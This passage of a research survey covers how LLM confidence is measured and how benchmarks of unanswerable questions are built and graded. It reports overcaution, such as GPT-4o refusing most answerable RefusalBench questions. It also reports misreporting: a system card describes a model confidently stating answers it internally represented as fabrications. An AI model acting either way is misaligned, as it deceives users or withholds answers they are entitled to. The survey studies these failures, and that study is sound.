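A researcher can also ask the model how confident it is, which is simpler than measuring entropy. This could distinguish the fixed model from the abstaining model, which tie on entropy when asked about Shakespeare's breakfast. The fixed model might state 90% confidence in bread and cheese, while the abstaining model might state a 1% chance of naming the right meal. Whether stated confidence works like this depends on how the researcher asks for it and what the number refers to.

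### Four ways to obtain a score

| Method | What the researcher does | What becomes the score |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | Asks for an answer and a confidence in one response | The number in the text |
| Number afterwards | Gets the answer, then asks in a second prompt how confident the model is in it | The number in the text |
| Hedging words | Lets the model answer in ordinary prose | A number that a judge assigns to phrases such as "probably" |
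| P(True) | Shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false | The probability of the token "True" |

*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) calls the first two methods one-stage and two-stage. In the one-stage form, the prompt that produces the answer also includes the request for a number, so the request could affect the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* by removing the request. Accuracy hardly changed, although the token probabilities of base models, which have had no instruction training, rose slightly.

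A judge has to convert hedging words into numbers. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Their prompt gave example phrases with scores between 0 and 1, based on research into how decisive people find such wording. On short texts, the judge's scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings.

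P(True) is a token probability, whereas the other three scores come from the text. Suppose a model is shown its answer "Canberra" and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "True" and 0.3 to "False". P(True) is 0.7, but under greedy decoding the model would write "True", as it would if the probability were 0.51 or 0.99. P(True) therefore requires access to token probabilities.

Researchers can also read probabilities from a stated number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the model's confidence with "0." and takes the probability P(d) of each possible next digit d:

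c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Adding 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, then c is 0.88, which reflects all three digits, while the printed digit would show only the 9.

These methods developed from three early papers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied P(True) and P(IK), the probability that a model assigns to knowing the answer. Large models were well calibrated on both, according to Calibration Ledger, a website that catalogues calibration results. Lin and colleagues (2022) examined whether models could express calibrated uncertainty in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) compared stated numbers with token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes their result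 as showing that the stated numbers can be better calibrated, because such training may distort token probabilities.

### What a number attached to "I don't know" means

If a model replies "Canberra, 95% confident", the number is the stated chance that Canberra is right. An abstention names no answer that could be right in this way. Suppose a model replies "I don't know, 95% confident" when someone asks who composed the unsigned minuet. The 95% could have at least three meanings:

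- The model has a 95% chance of failing to name the composer.
- There is a 95% chance that nobody knows who the composer was.
- The number means nothing, and the model wrote it because the format required one.

Zhang and colleagues found that smaller base models often gave confidence scores of 8 or 10 out of 10, with little variation between questions.

One grader might treat the abstention as correct, since the minuet has no known composer. Another might count only a definite, correct answer as a success. Both could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The first grader would give the model a score of (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. The second would give it (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, which is close to the worst possible. If the model had replied "I don't know, 5% confident", the scores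 would be reversed.

Existing tests use different conventions for stated confidence. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on questions about invented concepts and false premises. They treated the number as a rating of the model's ability to answer, so they expected refusals to come with low numbers. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 difficult expert questions, an AI judge compares each response with a reference answer. An abstention with 95% confidence would presumably count as a very overconfident error, even if the 95% stood for the model's confidence that it would fail.

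The choice of meaning can also change the result of a whole test. Suppose a model answers "I don't know, 95% confident" to 100 questions. Sixty of them have no known answer. The other forty do, but the model gets only four of those right when it has to guess.

| What the grader takes 95% to mean | Cases in which that was true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot give the right answer | 96 of 100 | Well calibrated |
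| Nobody knows the answer | 60 of 100 | Overconfident by 35 points |
| The response is a correct definite answer | 0 of 100 | Overconfident by 95 points |

To get a usable number, the prompt must name an event that a grader can check. Two questions cover the main possibilities:

- What is the probability that the available evidence establishes a definite answer to this question?
- If you had to give your best guess, what is the probability that it would match the accepted answer?

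The first number is the model's confidence that the question can be answered, and the second is its confidence in a proposed answer. Both should be high for the capital of Australia and low for the minuet. If a user asks for the mayor of a small town in 1931, the first might be 95% and the second 2%, because a local archive probably has a name that the model never learned. According to *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, most abstention methods rely only on the second number, so they would treat the mayor and the minuet alike.

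P(True) is still ambiguous when the model's own answer was "I don't know", because "True" could mean that the model lacks the answer or that abstaining was the right response. Researchers can avoid this by measuring confidence and abstention separately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models the chance of abstaining as a function of the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. From this, it estimates the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain.

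### Agreement with token probability and entropy

In an August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with internal measures in 30 open models. On eight multiple-choice tasks, the internal measure was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the options' probabilities added up to 1. Across individual questions, its average correlation with stated confidence was only 0.135.

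They also compared two internal measures, token probability and entropy, in one model, Qwen2.5-14B, using eight tasks with two prompts each. Stated confidence correlated positively with token probability in 15 of the 16 settings, with an average of 0.35. Its correlation with low entropy was negative in 11 of the 16, with an average of −0.11. The table shows four of the tasks, and a positive number in either column means that the measure agrees with stated confidence.

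| Task | Token probability, two prompts | Low entropy, two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicate questions | 0.58, 0.62 | −0.36, −0.14 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.39, 0.33 | −0.17, −0.11 |
| Judging grammar | 0.45, 0.57 | 0.23, 0.11 |
| Cause and effect | 0.14, −0.09 | 0.01, −0.35 |

The two columns use different stated numbers, so these results may not show that models report the probability of their answer rather than their entropy. Zhang and colleagues compared token probability with the model's stated confidence in its own answer, but they compared entropy with an average of its replies when asked about every option separately. If a model is certain of one option out of four, it might give scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0, which average 2.5. If it has no idea, it might give every option a 5, which raises the average to 5. Sensible reports can therefore produce a higher average when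 the model is less certain, which would make the correlation negative.

Duplicate-question detection suggests that this explains much of the contrast. The task has only two options, so the entropy depends only on the probability of the more likely one and falls as that probability rises. As long as the model chooses the more likely option, both internal measures rank the questions in the same order. The change from 0.58 to −0.36 therefore probably comes from the different stated numbers.

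Two tasks with free-form answers, TriviaQA and CoQA, allow a fairer comparison with entropy. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per question, calculated their semantic entropy and averaged the confidence stated in them. On TriviaQA, stated confidence correlated positively with low semantic entropy for all ten instruction-tuned models, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.59. On CoQA, which asks questions about supplied passages, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.25. The prompts included example answers with random confidence scores, which may have weakened the correlations on both tasks.

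The study is therefore poor evidence that stated confidence and entropy are opposed, but it does show that the agreement between stated confidence and an internal measure depends on the task and the measure. Zhang and colleagues do not treat even token probability as the model's true uncertainty. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) is less cautious about entropy. It defines a model's internal certainty as 1 minus its entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and calls the model overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than that.

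Suppose a model chooses among five positions and assigns 0.8 probability to one and 0.05 to each of the others. Its rescaled entropy is 0.48, so its internal certainty is 0.52. If it states a confidence of 0.8, the probability of its chosen position, this definition makes it overconfident by 0.28. The definition is even more misleading for the abstaining model, whose zero entropy would mean an internal certainty of 1. If that model stated a 1% chance that it knew Shakespeare's breakfast, it would seem underconfident by 0.99. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also found a correlation of about zero between raw word entropy and the uncertainty that should remain after taking the evidence into account.

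Stated confidence is no more reliable as a report of belief, because irrelevant wording can change it. Zhang and colleagues added short remarks before the questions they gave to three models. Praise raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10 and lowered its correlation with token probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised average confidence to 8.65. Telling the models to report their token probabilities made no significant difference. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks use only one prompt, so they cannot detect such effects.

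The numbers can still be useful. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy to 78.3%.

### Whether hedging matches inconsistency

A model should presumably hedge when its answer changes from one sample to the next, and it can speak more firmly when its answer stays the same. Researchers call this match between wording and consistency faithful calibration. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a model that always repeats the same fabrication in confident language is faithfully calibrated.

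Gani and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each step in a model's reasoning matches the model's internal confidence. They used the formula F = 1 − |D − C|, where D is the decisiveness of the wording and C is an estimate of internal confidence. They used three estimates of C. The first combines token probabilities with the model's internal activations and carries confidence over from earlier steps. The second uses token probabilities alone. For the third, they sampled ten continuations from the same point and counted how many agreed with the original step.

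| Model and questions | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Activations and probabilities | Probabilities alone | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, olympiad mathematics | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The DeepSeek model's wording was too decisive according to two of the estimates and not decisive enough according to the third, although all three came from the same text. The estimates disagree partly because of scale. The one based on probabilities alone divides its raw value by 8 and caps the result at 1, so a different divisor would give a different gap.

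Averaged over five sets of questions, these two models had faithfulness scores between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the estimate. These scores are weak evidence that the models' wording tracks their internal confidence, because wording with a constant decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75 if that confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gani and colleagues also found that training models to reason did not by itself improve the match between wording and confidence, and that prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed with reasoning models.

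Earlier models rarely hedged even when they had good reason to. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told ten models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of, then asked about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. They classed a fact as unknown to a model if all five answers sampled from that model were wrong. In paragraph-length responses, the models expressed uncertainty about only 0.8% to 6.0% of the facts they did not know. Only 8% of the facts Claude 3.5 Sonnet hedged about were unknown to it. The test measures whether models hedge about facts they don't know, not whether they hedge when their answers vary, because five identical wrong answers count the same as five different ones.

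Newer models still have the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions. In some conversations that monitoring had flagged, the descriptions indicated that the model represented invented facts as fabrications while writing them. The activations came from an earlier version of the model, and the sample does not show how common the mismatch is.

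### Training stated confidence to match the answers

*SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) trains models to state uncertainty that matches the spread of their own answers. The method samples several responses to each question and calculates a target from how much the responses differ. It then rewards the model for stating uncertainty close to that target, and applies the training only to the statements of uncertainty, not to the answers.

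The target is adapted from semantic entropy. A program scores how similar each pair of responses is, then lowers the score if their final answers differ. This distinguishes an answer of 52 from one of 53 even when the surrounding text is almost identical. The resulting entropy is 0 if all responses are equivalent and 1 if none resemble each other.

The table gives the expected calibration error, which groups responses by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

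| Questions | Prompting only | Trained on semantic entropy | Trained on SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.551 | 0.247 | 0.031 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.546 | 0.282 | 0.024 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.246 | 0.316 | 0.113 |

The improvement is large, but every question in the three sets has a correct answer. On the breakfast question, the same training would reward the fixed model for stating complete certainty in an answer it made up.

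Calibration training also works less well on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* tested a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT, measuring confidence as the average stated in the responses that gave the most common answer. Calibration error fell from 17.6% to 9.7% on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5% to 18.2% on other kinds.

Ordinary instruction training can make calibration worse. In multiple-choice tests by Zhang and colleagues, the calibration error of stated confidence averaged 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for instruction-tuned ones. For token probabilities, the error was about 0.13 to 0.14 and 0.29, respectively. Instruction training therefore removed the advantage of token probabilities. This partly fits Tian and colleagues' result, but stated confidence was no better calibrated than token probabilities after the training.

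### Calibration of frontier models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A single calibration figure therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private questions using the Brier score. Two models did better than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its odds of being right. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, although newer models were not always better.

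On Humanity's Last Exam, models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. In Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard, two models that answered about 22% and 20% of the questions correctly had calibration errors of 72 and 34 points, respectively. Errors across all 33 entries ranged from 34 to 89 points. The top entry had an accuracy of 25.3%, the same figure the University of Sydney (2026) gives for GPT-5, and a calibration error of 50 points. These models are no longer current, and the test exaggerates overconfidence relative to ordinary use because its makers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly.

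On a narrower task, stated confidence can contain almost no useful information. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could identify an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so stated confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

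Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model for its confidence before it had an answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, then estimated its chance of success on each. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received for a constant estimate of 10.3%.

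The selection probably accounts for some of this gap. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the conjectures with high estimates will include many that were overestimated. The result still matters for anyone who uses a model's estimates to choose which problems to attempt, since that involves the same selection.

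## How sets of unanswerable questions are built

Most of the tests of entropy and stated confidence described so far used questions with correct answers. Researchers need unanswerable questions to learn how a measure behaves when the model should abstain. They also need to know why each question is unanswerable, because the right response depends on the reason.

### Six reasons not to answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, sort unanswerable questions into six types. The examples below come from the collections they tested.

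| Reason | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Say that the organizers have not chosen a host |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Point out that Mark Twain wrote it |
| Missing context | A college counselor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | Say that the text doesn't mention it |
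| Unclear intent | When did we last miss the college basketball tournament? | Ask which team the user means |
| Outdated knowledge | What is the audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power*? | Give the date when the model's knowledge ends and suggest where to look |
| Personal view | Who is the most innovative inventor today? | Explain that it depends on the criteria, and perhaps offer several candidates |

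The types overlap, but they differ in what would make a question answerable. One more sentence about Betty and James would settle who wants to study science, while no added detail would reveal the host of the 2050 Olympics.

The right response to one type of unanswerable question can be wrong for another. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 14 model families on questions built from pages newer than their training data. Without a search tool, the models denied the premise in 32.4% of their responses. Denying the premise is right for the Orwell question, but a model that denies a recent event because it is missing from its training data is making a false statement.

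All six types differ from questions that have an answer a particular model doesn't know, such as the name of a small town's mayor in 1931. Some training methods label such questions by testing the model itself. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples 256 responses to a question and assigns it the answer "I don't know" if none is correct. That label applies to one model and may be wrong for the next version. Wagner found that answer confidence hardly separates unanswerable questions from those a model gets wrong, and saw the same pattern in CREPE, a set of real user questions, some of which contain false premises.

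Outdated knowledge is a borderline case, because the answer exists but is newer than the model's training data. A model can sometimes still infer or guess it. In *DeclineCraft*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% accuracy on the supposedly unanswerable questions, although all the pages were newer than its published cut-off date.

### Questions written to look answerable

The best-known handwritten collection is SQuAD 2.0. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced it, adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD. Paid online workers read articles and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that could not be answered from that paragraph. Each question had to mention people or things from the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. The workers also saw the existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write in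 the same style.

One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give. A careless reader might answer "the Bald Eagle Protection Act".

The rules prevent programs from using two shortcuts to identify unanswerable questions. If the questions were off topic, a program could detect them by counting the words they share with the paragraph. If the paragraph contained no plausible answer, a program could detect, for example, that the answer must be a company and that the paragraph doesn't mention one. The plausible answers worked as intended, since they exactly matched about half of the wrong answers that both programs and people gave to unanswerable questions.

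Unanswerable questions made by simple software were easier to detect than those people wrote for SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored programs from 0 to 100 on equal mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions. The best program scored 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0, 83.0 when software had paired questions with the wrong paragraph, and 89.6 when software had changed names or numbers in the questions or replaced words with their opposites.

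Handwritten questions can still contain cues, because the workers often made the same kinds of changes. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 21 swapped a name, number or date, 20 used an antonym, and 9 added or removed a negation. A model could learn to spot these edits without learning the general skill of judging whether a text supports an answer.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in *AGent*. They made unanswerable questions by matching real questions with similar paragraphs that did not answer them. They then trained six older reading models on SQuAD 2.0 or on their own set, and tested the models on unanswerable questions from both.

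| Training set | Score on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions | Score on AGent's unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2 | 49.4 |
| AGent | 29.6 | 81.4 |

AGent's questions are hard partly because Tran and colleagues kept only those that at least two models had tried to answer. But this filter doesn't explain why models trained on AGent did so badly on SQuAD 2.0. The models probably learned cues specific to each method of building questions.

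Current models do much better on SQuAD 2.0. According to *SAGE-QA* (2026), frontier models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions it tested, while open models without extra training answered 29% to 51%. The questions have been public since 2018, so some models may have seen them in training.

### Problems with a missing fact

Researchers can also delete a necessary fact from a solved problem. This keeps the topic, style and difficulty nearly constant. QuestBench, for example, deletes one variable from school mathematics problems, and *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes linguistic puzzles unsolvable by removing one example.

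Larger deletions are easier to notice. Kirichenko and colleagues removed everything before the final question in some problems, which left questions such as "How many bolts in total does it take?" A program could probably find most of these by length alone. The reasoning model s1.1 nevertheless interpreted the bolts question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

Smaller deletions are harder to notice. In another of their test problems, a man travels 400 km by train and the rest of the way by car in 6.5 hours. If he travels only 200 km by train, the journey takes half an hour longer. The problem asks for both speeds but omits the total distance D. With T for the speed of the train and C for that of the car, it gives

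400/T + (D − 400)/C = 6.5

200/T + (D − 200)/C = 7

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns. The same model answered 80 km/h for the train and 100 km/h for the car, which contradicts even the remaining facts. At those speeds, covering 200 km by car instead of by train would save half an hour, but in the problem it adds half an hour.

Answer options may also make a model more likely to ignore missing information. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the shortened school problems, which had no options, but on only 70% of multiple-choice mathematics problems shortened in the same way. The rates for OpenAI's o1 were 95% and 70%. The options are a likely cause of the lower rates, although the problems also differ in difficulty.

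Deleting text doesn't make a question unanswerable if the question can be answered without it. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected one set of search queries because many could be answered without the passage that was supposed to contain the answer.

### Invented subjects and open questions

Suppose a researcher invents a disease, Marlow–Teague syndrome, and asks a model which drug treats it. No training text describes the disease, so the model cannot have learned a treatment, and any drug it names is a fabrication. The same method works with invented people or scientific papers, as long as the name or title doesn't belong to a real one.

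However, a model could do well on questions about invented diseases by abstaining whenever a name is unfamiliar, and it would then also abstain on questions about real but rare ones. ALCUNA, a set of biology questions, reduces this problem by supplying facts about species related to its invented ones. Only some of the questions can be answered from those facts, so the unfamiliar name alone does not show whether a question is answerable.

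Other researchers collect questions that already have no known answer. *Known Unknown Questions* and a similar set in the BIG-Bench test collection include questions about future events and unsolved problems. These questions need no artificial edits, but a model could learn to recognize them by subject, for example by abstaining whenever a question mentions a distant year. Several models abstained on nearly all of the BIG-Bench questions. Abstaining also stops being right once an open question is answered, for example when the organizers choose a host for the 2050 Olympics.

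### Documents with deliberate defects

*RefusalBench* starts with a question and a document that answers it, then introduces a defect. It has 176 instructions for doing this, covering six kinds of defect. A document might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or omit the name of its chief executive. The question and document can also differ in their level of detail, as when the question asks for a city's average income but the document lists only two people's salaries.

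The instructions specify a weak, medium or strong defect. A weak defect should leave the question answerable, so it tests whether the model is too cautious. Medium and strong defects require the model to refuse. Several language models write the altered versions, and a version enters the test only if all of them approve it.

For the single-document set, the researchers used 100 questions that every frontier model in the study had answered correctly from the original document. If a model then fails, the cause is probably the defect rather than the difficulty of the question. This is an advantage over collections where a model may abstain or answer wrongly just because the subject is obscure.

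A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with single documents, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several documents, at 47.4%. Models often cited missing information when the defect was an ambiguity or a mismatch of detail. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

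Deliberate defects may be easier to spot than natural ones. Real documents can contradict each other implicitly, through different dates or definitions, while a document with two revenue figures has an obvious conflict. A developer could also train a model on the 176 patterns and raise its score without improving its judgement of ordinary documents.

### Why each question needs an answerable twin

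A program that answers "I don't know" to every question gets a perfect score on a set that contains only unanswerable questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes such a test, with 100 items that all require abstention. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100 when told to abstain if they lacked evidence, so the result cannot distinguish them from that program.

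Including answerable questions in a test set shows whether a model refuses too often. On *RefusalBench*'s single-document set, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. On SQuAD 2.0, where about half of the test questions have answers, a program that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100.

An ordinary mixture can still reward shortcuts if the answerable questions differ in topic or style. An answerable twin prevents this by matching the unanswerable question in everything except the change that removes the answer. Researchers can then compare how often a model abstains on each version:

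Sensitivity = abstention rate without an answer − abstention rate with an answer

Sensitivity is zero for a model that always abstains or never abstains, and 100 percentage points for one that abstains exactly when the answer is missing.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, measured this difference in eight recent models. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers, each with an option to abstain. They made an unanswerable version of each question by replacing the right option with another wrong one. The models answered each version three times.

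ChatGPT Astra, an OpenAI model, abstained in about 74% of cases with no right option, more than any other model. But it also abstained in 63.0% of cases that had one, so its sensitivity, the difference between the two rates, was only 11.1 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had a similar sensitivity of 10.8 points, and the average was 5.05. The difference was statistically significant only for these two models. Two other OpenAI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra, almost never abstained when the right option was present.

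A model can have low sensitivity without handling missing answers badly. If it can't identify what an Arctic study found, it can't detect that the right option has been removed, and abstaining on both versions may be reasonable. Twins are most informative when the model can answer the answerable version, which *RefusalBench* tries to ensure.

### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench combines many of these methods in one test. Kirichenko and colleagues searched for papers on abstention and uncertainty in language models, followed the links in 183 of them, and listed 82 candidate datasets. They checked whether abstention was right for at least some questions in each dataset, and whether the data was public and suitably licensed. They excluded SelfAware, the set Wagner used, because it doesn't label why each question is unanswerable. The final 20 datasets include three that they made by deleting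 context, and together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions.

They tested 20 models and used another language model to decide whether each response was an abstention. Their main metric was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A program that always abstains would have perfect recall, so they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so they concentrated on recall.

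Recall was nearly perfect on BIG-Bench's open questions but nearly zero on MediQ, which asks medical questions after removing the description of the patient. Average recall across the datasets hardly changed with model size but fell sharply after training for reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.64 |
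| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, trained from Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Kirichenko and colleagues report that recall fell by an average of 24% after reasoning training. The table shows that this figure is in percentage points, with drops of 20 points for the Llama model and 28 for the Qwen model. In relative terms, the Llama model lost 30% of its correct abstentions and the Qwen model lost 39%.

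The reasoning often mentioned a problem that the final answer did not reflect. For a question about a sliding ladder, s1.1's reasoning noted that the ladder's length was missing and tried several possible lengths, but s1.1 still chose one of the four options. With longer reasoning, its accuracy rose, while its recall stayed the same or fell.

The 24-point drop comes from only two pairs of models, and the test procedure may have contributed to it. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer", which could encourage a definite reply. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, but its recall was 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. More reasoning effort had no consistent effect on o1.

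### Results from newer models

A larger comparison supports the finding about reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, using samples from AbstentionBench and QuestBench. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. This pattern came mainly from four of the six pairs, and it appeared even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. People given similar questions recognized the unanswerable ones more reliably than the models did, and spent about as long on them as on the answerable ones.

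*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found the same tendency with 6,069 image-instruction pairs for robots. More reasoning effort made GPT 5.4 abstain less often, and model size had little effect within the GPT 5.4 family.

The reward used in training may matter more than reasoning itself. If a model is rewarded only for correct answers, it gains more on average by guessing than by abstaining. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and gave it partial credit for abstaining. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the prompt called for more caution. A standard instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. Training on mathematics therefore improved abstention on other subjects, at least when the prompt asked for caution.

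Pan and colleagues tested three commercial models on six AbstentionBench datasets. The table gives their abstention recall in percent.

| Reason for abstaining | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100.0 | 95.7 | 82.6 |
| Missing context, questions about stereotypes | 100.0 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Missing context, mathematics | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| False premise | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
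| Personal view | 85.7 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Outdated knowledge | 73.2 | 35.7 | 19.6 |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per dataset, so small differences mean little. Even so, all three models missed at least 30% of the unanswerable mathematics problems and false premises.

The low scores for outdated knowledge are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's result to overconfidence, but outdated labels could also explain it. AbstentionBench labeled these questions unanswerable because their answers had changed between October and December 2024, after the models it first tested had finished training. A newer model could have learned the new answers, and if Pan and colleagues kept the original labels, the test would count its correct replies as failures to abstain.

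## How question labels and automatic graders are checked

Every score on a test of abstention depends on someone's judgement that the question is unanswerable and a grader's judgement of whether the response was an abstention. A model can be wrongly marked as fabricating if it correctly answers a question that was mislabelled as unanswerable, or if it abstains and the grader doesn't recognize the abstention.

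### Questions wrongly marked unanswerable

Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, re-examined 800 questions that earlier annotators had marked unanswerable. Of these, 450 came from Natural Questions, a collection of English Google searches. The other 350 were in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu and came from TyDi QA, a collection of questions written by native speakers. In both collections, annotators had looked for a paragraph that answered the question on a single Wikipedia page. Asai and Choi chose only questions for which all the original annotators had found no answer. They and five native speakers then searched the web for answers and sorted the questions by why the annotators had found none.

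| Finding | English | Five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question paired with the wrong page | 25% | 61% |
| Needs a longer explanation than one paragraph gives | 20% | 7% |
| Needs facts from several paragraphs or pages | 6% | 15% |
| Too vague, subjective or garbled to answer | 38% | 8% |
| False premise | 3% | 2% |
| Answer was on the page, but annotators missed it | 8% | 7% |

Only the last row consists of labels that were wrong by the collections' own rules. The first three rows, about half of the English questions and over four-fifths of the others, are valid questions that the page did not answer. One Japanese question, about Vincent Thomas Lombardi's age when he died, came with a page about a voice actor. The answer, 57, was on Lombardi's own page. Asai and Choi found short answers to 119 of the English questions, about three-quarters of them outside Wikipedia. A researcher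 who gives such questions to a language model without the page can't keep the label "unanswerable".

The garbled questions cause a different problem, because a program can do well on them by recognizing fragments, without judging whether any evidence supports an answer. One reads "the judds love can build a bridge album", which names a record but asks nothing. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) checked another 100 unanswerable items from Natural Questions and found that 20% were not questions and 4% were vague. Asai and Choi's share is higher, probably because they also counted ambiguous and subjective questions.

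Questions can also be labeled answerable when they are not. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators re-examined questions that already had a yes or no answer and judged 9% of those from TyDi QA and 13% of those from another collection, BoolQ-X, to be unanswerable from the text. One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage never mentioned Australia. A grader using the original label would mark a model that abstained on that question as too cautious.

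Handwritten questions contain errors too. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7 had an answer in the paragraph. In the *SAGE-QA* test, frontier models answered about one in ten of these questions. If about 7% of the questions in that test were also answerable, many of the models' answers may have been correct.

Tran and colleagues found error rates of 6% and 5% in the two sets they made by matching questions with new paragraphs. They call this slightly lower than the 7% rate for SQuAD 2.0, but samples of 100 are too small to establish a difference of one or two points. Seven errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%.

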